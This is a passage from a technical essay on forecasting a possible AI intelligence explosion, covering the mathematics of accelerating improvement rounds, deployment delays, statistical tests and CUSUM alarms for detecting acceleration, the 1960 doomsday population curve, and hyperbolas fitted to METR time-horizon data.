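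2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make a new chip.

| Doublings completed | Computer speed (start = 1) | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
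| 5 | 32 | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.4 days before year 4 | 5.25 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes before year 4 | 7.75 years |

With the minimum, growth settles into one doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year, which is still extremely fast but exponential. The two histories are identical for the first 3.75 years, so nobody could tell from past speeds which one they were in. They would have to know how quickly a factory can make a new chip. If the minimum were one day, the histories would separate only after about a thousandfold improvement, and speed would then double every day.

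A singularity can occur even if each round takes more than half as long as the one before. If round n took 2/n² years, infinitely many rounds would fit into 3.3 years. If it took 2/n years, there would be no singularity, but computers would still double in speed about 80 times in the first decade and about 12,000 times in two decades. Growth without a singularity can therefore be far beyond what people could manage.

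Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used different figures and a continuous equation. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Depending on how much people spend on the machines, his equations reach infinity after about 5, 11 or 21 years. In the 11-year case, he put the starting point in 2025 and expected at least 100-fold growth over the period, rather than literally infinite growth. He also relied on computing costs continuing to fall, which Ord notes has required more and more labour and capital.

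### A fixed delay

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reached a matching result for the feedback equation from the previous section. They assumed that people and AI systems keep finding improvements all the time, but that each improvement joins the research workforce only after a delay D. Research effort now depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's:

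dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ.

Writing B for A^β simplifies this to

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant and r is the returns ratio λ/β. During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software that existed before the start, so it is finite and B can grow only by a finite amount. The same reasoning then applies to the next D months, and to every later period. A fixed delay of any length therefore rules out a singularity, whatever the value of r. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds when improvements arrive at random times.

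If r is above 1, growth still accelerates. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and r of about 1.39, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Compared with the start, software that was 100 times better would be 10,000 times better 6.4 months later and 100 million times better 6.4 months after that.

The early part of the curve changes even more. Without a delay, the worked example in the previous section reaches infinity after 16.7 months. With a three-month delay and the other figures unchanged, software is only about ten times better by then, assuming its level was constant before the start. A forecast that leaves out deployment time can therefore be badly wrong long before software approaches infinity.

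The theorem assumes that all feedback passes through the delay. It would not apply if some improvements took effect immediately, as when a change makes AI systems already in use cheaper to run.

### Whether rounds can keep getting shorter

A fixed delay is a strong assumption, because AI researchers could also work on reducing it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this argument about training, which it says takes about three months for a leading model. If researchers double the efficiency of training, they can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time, provided enough of the work can run in parallel.

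Forethought's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer, but it continues. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, two are needed.

That estimate assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training still takes 100 or 30 days. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinite in that model.

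| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the singularity take two to three and a half times as long to arrive but doesn't prevent it, because training in the model is continuous. Each improvement therefore has some effect straight away, and there is no minimum round length. The table helps in judging how much slow training would delay an explosion, but not whether training time has a lower limit.

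Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives some historical reason to expect shorter rounds, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. But so far companies have mostly used these gains to train larger models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that on this trend leading runs could last a year by around 2029. This is weak evidence of a lower limit on the length of a round, because companies that cared more about speed could choose shorter runs. It does show that greater efficiency does not automatically shorten the rounds.

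The length of a round also depends on what AI is improving. An AI system can take seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the instructions and tools that developers build around a model. A better method for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months to produce a new model. New chip factories take years to build, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to the machines that now print the finest chip patterns would take decades.

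A forecaster can't just use the fastest of these loops, because the short ones change only a small part of the system. Ord expects an AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to make some gains and then run out of them unless the model inside also improves. He thinks AI could shorten each kind of loop substantially, but only down to some minimum. This engineering judgement does not follow from his theorem. It is plausible because training and manufacturing take some time however good the design is, but nobody knows whether the minimum is a month or an hour.

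### Reading an acceleration

Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows about 310-fold in a year but is still finite at every later date. Anyone who assumes the power-law equation will nevertheless conclude that a singularity is coming, because in that equation all super-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. The power law doesn't fit these growth rates, though. Under it, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line, so a rate that rose from 10% to 20% in one month would become infinite a month later instead of reaching 30%.

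Shrinking doubling times are not enough to show a singularity either. A doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain, so a one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time halves with each round, from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, just as it does in Solomonoff's example. But after a year, A has gone through only four rounds and is about 33,000 times its starting value. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

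If rounds have a minimum length and each one improves AI by a fixed percentage, Ord expects growth to pass through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI ability levels off near a ceiling, which may be far below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. A lack of training data or the limits of silicon chips could impose that ceiling.

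An equation fitted to data from the super-exponential phase could describe that phase well and still give a date for a singularity that never comes. When growth changed to the faster exponential, the growth rate would stop rising. This might be misread as the feedback fading, even though AI would be improving faster than ever.

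## How early an acceleration could be detected

The feedback equation gives a single date, but real improvements arrive one at a time and at irregular intervals. A lucky run of discoveries can look like an acceleration, and an unlucky run can hide one. Li and colleagues added this randomness to the equation and calculated how widely the date could vary and how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating growth from steady growth. Both results depend mainly on the size of the improvements. The observer can tell the difference with more than half of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but only near the end if it consists of a few large ones.

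### Improvements that arrive at random

In this model, software quality A stays level until an improvement arrives, then jumps by a fixed percentage. As with the decay of a radioactive atom, the chance of an arrival tomorrow doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. The arrival rate is proportional to A^ε, where ε is the growth exponent, so when ε is positive, each improvement makes the next one likely to come sooner.

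If every improvement doubles A and ε is 0.39 as in the earlier worked example, the average waits shrink as the doubling times did there, from 4.5 months to 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. They add up to 19.0 months.

Randomness does not change the threshold, which stays at a returns ratio r of 1. If r is above 1, infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time with probability 1. If r is 1 or less, the waits between improvements never get shorter on average, and growth never reaches infinity. Li and colleagues prove this for any mixture of improvement sizes, provided the sizes are independent and every improvement is a gain.

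The model does not include setbacks in growth. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) added random fluctuations to a similar growth equation and found that large fluctuations could rule out a singularity within any reasonable time, and moderate ones could make singular growth look exponential.

The next table shows how the date of the singularity varies in the model without setbacks. All four rows start with the same growth rate.

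| Each improvement raises A by | Average first wait | Average date (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance of a date within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 15 months | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The date varies little when each improvement is 1%, because hundreds of short waits average out. With doublings, the first wait alone accounts for 42% of the variance, so a slow start can delay everything that follows. Large steps also make a very early date more likely, because two or three improvements that arrive quickly are enough to bring it forward.

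Real improvements differ in size, which widens the range further. Among all mixtures with the same starting rate and average date, equal sizes give the most predictable date. The standard deviation of the date is 37% of the average when every improvement is a doubling, and 49% in one mixture of sizes with an exact solution.

### Why the forecast does not sharpen

As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in months, but not as a share of the time left. After each doubling, the rest of the process is a copy of the original with every wait multiplied by 0.76, so the average time left and the spread around it shrink by the same factor.

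For doublings, the average time left before the singularity is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. If the expected doubling time is one month, the singularity is on average 4.2 months away, but it could easily be two months or seven. Even a forecaster who knew every number in the equation could not narrow this range.

The forecast date also keeps moving. If the first doubling came on the first day, the expected date would move from 19.0 months away to 14.5. Each day without a doubling, it moves a day later.

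The doubling time is therefore a better guide than the calendar for anyone planning a response. If a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity, then in the model with doublings it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The worked example starts at 4.5 months, so even a government that began preparing on the first day would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

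All this assumes that the forecaster knows r. Uncertainty about r is different because more data can reduce it. Without chance, the wait is 1/(εg), where g is the starting growth rate, so it becomes extremely long when ε is close to zero.

Suppose a forecaster considers every value of ε between 0 and 0.39 equally likely. There is a 90% chance that ε lies between 0.039 and 0.39, where the wait is between 17 months and 14 years. There is a 9% chance that it lies between 0.0039 and 0.039, where the wait is between 14 and 139 years. Each successive range is a tenth as likely as the one before but has waits ten times as long, so every range adds 38 months to the expected wait. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected wait is infinite, even though the wait is finite for every positive ε and the median wait is less than three years.

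The same thing happens whenever a forecaster gives some weight to values of r just above 1. For illustration, Li and colleagues used a spread for r that matches one published range, from 0.73 to 2.09. This spread implies a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. Forecasters are therefore better off giving a median, or the probability of a singularity by a stated year, than an expected date.

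### A test for acceleration

Li and colleagues asked how early an observer could distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth. Under steady growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, while under accelerating growth each improvement raises the logarithm of that rate by ℓ. If each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, then ℓ equals ε log(1 + h), which is 0.0039 for 1% improvements and 0.27 for doublings.

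The observer records the first n waits and then decides. The best guide is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under accelerating growth divided by its probability under steady growth. Its logarithm is

Σ [kℓ − (e^(kℓ) − 1) × q₀τₖ], summed from k = 0 to n − 1,

where τₖ is the wait after k improvements and q₀ is the starting arrival rate. A positive total favours acceleration.

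For the fifth wait in the doubling example, steady growth predicts an average of 4.5 months and acceleration predicts 1.5 months. A wait of 4.5 months adds −0.87 to the total, a wait of 1.5 months adds +0.42, and a wait of 2.5 months adds nothing. The first wait never contributes, because steady growth and acceleration predict the same average for it.

Later waits are more informative because the gap between the two predictions keeps growing. If growth is accelerating, the wait after k improvements adds about (kℓ)²/2 to the evidence on average while the gap is small, and n waits add about ℓ²n³/6 in total. A given error rate requires a fixed amount of evidence, so n must be proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). For a 5% chance of error in either direction, n is about 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3) when ℓ is small.

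An acceleration can therefore be detected sooner when progress comes in smaller steps. If every improvement were an eighth as large, the test would need four times as many of them. But for the same overall growth they would arrive eight times as often, so the test would take about half as long.

| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements needed | Average time of verdict | Software quality by then (start = 1) | Average time left (90% range) |
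|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 | 10.1 months (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 | 5.6 months (4.4–6.9) |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 | 1.7 months (0.9–2.8) |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 | 8 days (2–19 days) |

With doublings, improvements are arriving about eleven times as fast by the time of the verdict as they were at the start. A government that needed a year to respond would be too late in every row of the table.

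### Advantages a real observer would not have

These figures are illustrations of the mathematics and do not forecast real events. Li and colleagues chose the experiment to be as favourable to the observer as possible:

- The observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived.
- The observer knows the baseline arrival rate, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if there were one.
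- Any acceleration begins at the start of the record, so the observer doesn't have to work out when it began.
- The observer makes one decision, after a number of improvements fixed in advance.

Seeing every improvement is hard because somebody has to decide what counts as one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Someone counting discoveries could reasonably report 722, 719 or 372. The choice also affects the test, because combining several small improvements into a larger one changes the pattern of waits. It is also unclear which row of the table is closest to reality, because the size of an improvement in the model has no direct counterpart in the data.

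An observer who didn't know the baseline would have to estimate it from the same record. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that this would take about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 1% improvements, the observer would then detect an acceleration after about 9 months instead of 6.6, with 7.5 months left.

A more basic problem is that the strength of the acceleration is unknown. A very weak acceleration produces almost the same record as steady growth, so no test with a fixed number of observations can detect every acceleration. The observer first has to choose the weakest one worth detecting.

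No simpler statistic calculated from the same record can beat the likelihood ratio. An observer inside an AI company might do better with other evidence, such as how long each round of training and deployment takes.

### Alarms that run continuously

In practice, a monitor would recheck the data every month for an acceleration that could begin at any time. Repeating an ordinary test each month would raise too many false alarms, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of giving at least one in twelve independent months of steady growth. Li and colleagues leave continuous monitoring of their model as an open problem, but statisticians have studied the general problem since the 1950s under the name sequential change detection.

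Every method for detecting a change has to balance false alarms against delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes how a detector set to catch changes quickly becomes "trigger-happy", while one that is too cautious takes a long time to detect a real change. Statisticians therefore judge a method by the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a real change.

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Every observation gets a score, which is positive if the observation looks more like the changed state than the normal one. The monitor adds up the scores, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

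new total = max(0, old total + score).

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. Without the resets, the total would fall far below zero during a long normal period, and a real change would have to offset that whole deficit before the alarm sounded.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, gives an example in which the normal average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. From the eighth observation, the average rises to about 56.5. Each observation's score is the number of standard deviations it lies above 50, minus 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 suits a monitor designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

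| Observation | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (change begins) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
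| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds at observation 12, the fifth after the change. A threshold of 4 would detect the change two observations earlier, but a threshold of 2 would give a false alarm at observation 4, before the change. A rule that reacts only to single values more than three standard deviations from 50 would have missed the change, because no value is that far from 50.

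With the threshold at 5, false alarms are 465 observations apart on average, or 39 years if the data were monthly. The average delay would be 4 months for a rise of two standard deviations, 10 months for a rise of one, and 38 months for a rise of half a standard deviation. The simple three-standard-deviation rule would take almost 13 years to detect the smallest of these rises. Even the 10-month delay would use up more than half of the 16.7 months in the worked example.

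A monitor who already suspects a change can start the total at half the threshold instead of at zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. It helps only if the change is already under way when monitoring starts, as it might be just after a company gives an AI system control of its experiments.

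For rare false alarms, the delay follows a simple approximate formula, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out:

average delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / D,

where D is the average score after the change, with each score calculated as a log-likelihood ratio. For a rise of one standard deviation, D is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about five observations to the delay. Halving the size of the rise divides D by four and so makes the delay four times as long. Weak changes are thus a bigger problem for the monitor than strict limits on false alarms.

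### Changes that keep growing

The standard formula assumes that a change happens once and then stays the same size, but an acceleration keeps getting stronger. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) study changes like this, using a new wave of a pandemic as their example. They show that the detection delay is then roughly the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

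Suppose a monthly measure of progress starts to rise by a quarter of a standard deviation every month. If the monitor is set to allow one false alarm in ten years, this formula gives a delay of about 8 months. Allowing only one in a hundred years raises the delay to about 9 months. If the measure instead rose once by one standard deviation and stayed there, the same tightening would raise the delay from about 10 months to 14. A strict limit on false alarms is therefore practical when monitoring for an acceleration, though an extra month of delay matters more when progress is getting faster.

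A change that grows over time also complicates the calculation. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the first three observations are 1, 0 and 10. After two observations, the first doesn't look like the start of a change, but the third is so high that the first becomes the most likely starting point. A simple running total can't return to an earlier starting point, so the monitor has to keep recalculating the total for a range of possible starting dates.

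All these calculations assume that the monitor knows what normal data look like. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) relaxes this assumption with a method that guarantees a limit on the frequency of false alarms even when the monitor doesn't know the exact distribution of the data before or after the change.

People monitoring for a change without knowing how strong it will be can design the test for the weakest change they care about. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) gives conditions under which this is the best choice, and applies the method to data from 35 aircraft flights. The threshold allowed less than one false alarm per 1,000 observations on average. The method raised one false alarm in the 35 flights and, in the others, detected the arriving aircraft after an average of 10.8 seconds.

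Researchers have no equivalent of the 35 flights to practise on for AI progress, and its normal state is harder to define. A CUSUM alarm shows that the data have changed but not why. If a company doubles its supply of chips, progress may speed up and set off the alarm even though the feedback is no stronger. The monitor would have to allow for such outside inputs, just as Fermi allowed for the size of the pile. Finding a breakpoint in old capability data is easier in one respect, because researchers can also use data from after the change.

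Outsiders mostly lack the data that a continuous alarm would need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard indicators to them and to independent auditors. The indicators for detecting the start of an explosion would include the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Some companies already publish such figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven, and no one can establish a baseline from a measure that companies report irregularly or define differently each time.

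## Fitting a date to an accelerating curve

A forecaster can fit an accelerating curve to past data and read off the date at which the curve becomes infinite. This requires no access to AI companies and no theory of what causes the growth. In the best-known forecast of this kind, the human population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The real population stayed fairly close to the curve for more than thirty years.

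### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual equation for a population N, dN/dt = aN, where a is births minus deaths per person. Biologists often let a fall as the population grows, because animals compete for food, and this produces an S-shaped curve that levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may live better. They therefore let a rise with N:

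dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1+1/k).

This is the feedback equation again, with 1/k in place of the growth exponent ε. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where K is a constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. When k is 1 the curve is a hyperbola, and 1/N falls in a straight line that reaches zero at t₀. A forecaster can extend that line much as Fermi extended his.

The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose t₀, K and k to make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

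N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from this curve by 7%. On the curve, the population always doubles in about half the time left before the fitted date, so the doubling time is 33 years in 1960 and about five years in 2016.

The forecast seemed to become more precise as the date approached. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own margin was five and a half years either side, so the equation could not identify an exact day. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

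### How the population left the curve

The table compares the curve with the United Nations' current estimates. The last column shows when a straight line through the values of 1/N for each row's year and for ten years earlier would reach zero.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Date implied by the latest decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2008 |
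| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2015 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2030 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2041 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 2064 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 2083 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 2102 |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says that it began to fall behind around 1993. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Fast growth in that decade had put the population about 12% ahead of the curve, and slower growth took more than twenty years to erase the lead, so the forecast would have seemed to be holding in 1990 to anyone who checked only the total.

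The last column shows an earlier warning sign. After 1970, the implied date moved later by more than ten years every decade, so it kept getting further away. Fermi's forecasts, by contrast, settled as the pile approached its critical layer. Any forecaster who fits a singularity can check for this drift by refitting the curve as new data arrive.

Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen's criticism is fair to the equation but less fair to the paper, which proposed halving the birth rate, to little more than two children per family, to control population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected society to limit its growth. Von Foerster's subtitle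 also makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. On that reading, the useful conclusion was that such growth had to end before about 2026, and it did. This was easy to miss in 1960, when Time introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race".

The margin of five and a half years also depended on the assumption that one equation described the whole record. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extending the hyperbolic part gives a date of 2030. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve by eye and finds that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

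### Kremer's explanation

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed, without explaining why, that larger populations grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use it, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If land is also limited and extra food leads to more children rather than richer lives, population rises to whatever level technology can feed. The population's percentage growth rate is then also proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola with k = 1.

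Kremer found that population growth had risen roughly in proportion to population for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed in order of size by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The pattern is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could farm.

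In Kremer's mechanism, the loop broke when richer parents had fewer children, because better technology then no longer produced more people to have ideas. A forecaster who understood the mechanism in 1970 would have known to watch family size, which was already falling in many countries, instead of waiting for total population to fall below the curve. The writer Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers.

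### Oscillations that get faster

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, the physicist behind the "dragon-kings" mentioned earlier, looked for a second clue to the critical date in the fluctuations around the curve. In its usual form, their equation for the logarithm y of a growing quantity is

y = A + (t_c − t)^m × [B + C cos(ω log(t_c − t) − φ)],

where t_c is the critical date. The first part of the bracket makes growth accelerate towards t_c. The cosine adds oscillations, and each cycle is shorter than the last by the factor e^(2π/ω). If ω is 7, a peak ten years before the critical date is followed by one 4.1 years before it and another 1.7 years before it. The spacing of the peaks therefore points to the date.

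In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output were both compatible with a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970 and took this as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun. That interpretation makes the forecast hard to refute, because further acceleration would support the date and a slowdown would count as the transition.

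Runchey argues that the method could be stricter than this. Someone who applied it to AI could state in advance that the forecast fails if m falls outside the range from 0 to 1, if the oscillations do not appear, or if the date passes without a change. Fits to financial crashes usually put ω between about 6 and 8, so a very different value would also be suspicious. But the equation has seven unknown numbers, and Runchey considers METR's record of AI ability too short to estimate them. With that many unknowns, a forecaster can also mistake a few irregular model releases for a cycle.

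### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) started from the mechanism that would make growth accelerate instead of from the curve. If computers can easily replace workers, then as computing gets cheaper, the owners of machines should receive a growing share of income and productivity should grow faster and faster. He checked whether economic data showed these changes.

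Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as the theory requires, but at that pace it would take about a century to reach the level associated with a singularity. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, but economists can repeat the tests with new figures. The tests would also detect an AI explosion late, since AI could speed up its own development well before it changed national income.

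### Three curves through five points

Suppose a measure of AI ability has the values 102, 109, 127, 144 and 163 in five successive years. The table compares these values with the exponential 100 × 1.13^t, the hyperbola 1000/(10 − t), and an S-curve that levels off at 1,000.

| Year | Measured | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 109 | 113 | 111 | 113 |
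| 2 | 127 | 128 | 125 | 128 |
| 3 | 144 | 144 | 143 | 145 |
| 4 | 163 | 163 | 167 | 163 |
| 6 | – | 208 | 250 | 206 |
| 8 | – | 266 | 500 | 256 |
| 9 | – | 300 | 1,000 | 283 |
| 10 | – | 339 | no finite value | 313 |
| 30 | – | 3,912 | – | 884 |

The typical error over the five measured years is 1.9% for the exponential, 1.8% for the hyperbola and 2.1% for the S-curve. These errors are too similar to choose between the curves, yet the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 10 and the S-curve never passes 1,000.

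More data would help distinguish the curves, but how soon depends on how accurate the measurements are. If they are accurate to 2%, the hyperbola can be distinguished from the exponential in year 5, when it is 9% higher. If they could be wrong by a factor of two, it can be distinguished only after year 8, with less than two years left. The exponential and the S-curve take much longer to tell apart.

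The forecaster also has to choose the exponent k. If ε is written as 1/k, the time left in the feedback equation is k divided by the present growth rate. For a quantity that doubles every 4.3 months, the time left is about 6 months if k is 1, 12 months if k is 2 and 21 years if k is 40. A hyperbola with a large k and a distant date looks almost exactly like an exponential, so data that are close to exponential can make the estimated date of a singularity later but cannot rule one out.

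### Hyperbolas fitted to AI data

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious essay from February 2026, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on a well-known test, the price of running models, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of papers about "emergent" abilities. For each measure, it tries many dates and looks for one that fits better than the dates on either side. Only the number of papers, which reflects researchers' interest in AI rather than what AI can do, has such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four, the fit keeps improving as the date moves further away and the hyperbola flattens into a line, so the best-fitting date is just the last one searched and isn't a meaningful forecast. The share of code has only two data points, which any hyperbola of this kind fits perfectly.

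Most serious attempts to fit a date use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with 50% success. Unlike a population, this measure can reach infinity, because a system that succeeded half the time at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An infinite horizon would not by itself show that AI progress had become self-accelerating.

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, one analyst fitted hyperbolas to METR's figures and got a date of November 2025 with an exponent of 1, May 2026 with 2, November 2026 with 3 and December 2027 with 5. The first three dates have passed without AI systems becoming able to complete tasks of any length. The hyperbolas had seemed to fit much better than an exponential because the analyst fitted them to the horizons themselves but fitted the exponential to the horizons' logarithms, which gives less weight to large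 gaps in hours at the recent end. When a reader fitted both to the horizons, the exponential had about half the error of the hyperbola with exponent 2. The exponential also fit better when both were fitted to the logarithms. There was a sign of this in the original analysis, where the fit kept improving until the exponent reached 40, at which point the hyperbola is nearly exponential.

Other forecasters have fitted different curves to the same record. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve and places recent progress in its nearly straight middle, but concedes that a plateau is not certain. METR's finding in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up is evidence against that fit. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a singular curve has more support if AI has to match human reliability at each task length, instead of a fixed 50%.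 People fail more often at longer tasks, so this standard gets easier as tasks get longer. The predicted date then depends partly on how well researchers have measured human failure.

The most direct test is in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which fits four kinds of growth to METR's individual task results and finds that they describe the past equally well. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the average forecast date is July 2032 with exponential growth and December 2029 with the steepest accelerating curve, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reaches tasks that long. The analysis also fits a curve with a singularity, starting from a range of dates for the singularity that seemed plausible beforehand. The data hardly change that range, so they contain almost no information about the date.

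A longer record would reduce this uncertainty only if the same process kept producing the data. If AI takes over the research from people, the growth exponent could change, and the fitted date would be wrong even if every past point lay exactly on the curve.

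## Forecasting sudden gains in ability during training

A curve fitted to past progress can't predict an ability that models don't yet show. Such abilities sometimes appear suddenly, either from one model size to the next or within a single training run. If skill at AI research appeared suddenly, the feedback loop could strengthen much faster than the overall trend suggested. Researchers can forecast some of these jumps, but the most reliable forecasts so far are for small models and a skill whose inner workings they already understand.

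### Scaling laws for loss

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss, which measures how bad these predictions are, is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. When loss falls by 0.1 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.1 times as much probability as before.

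Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

L = L₀ + a/N^x + b/D^y.

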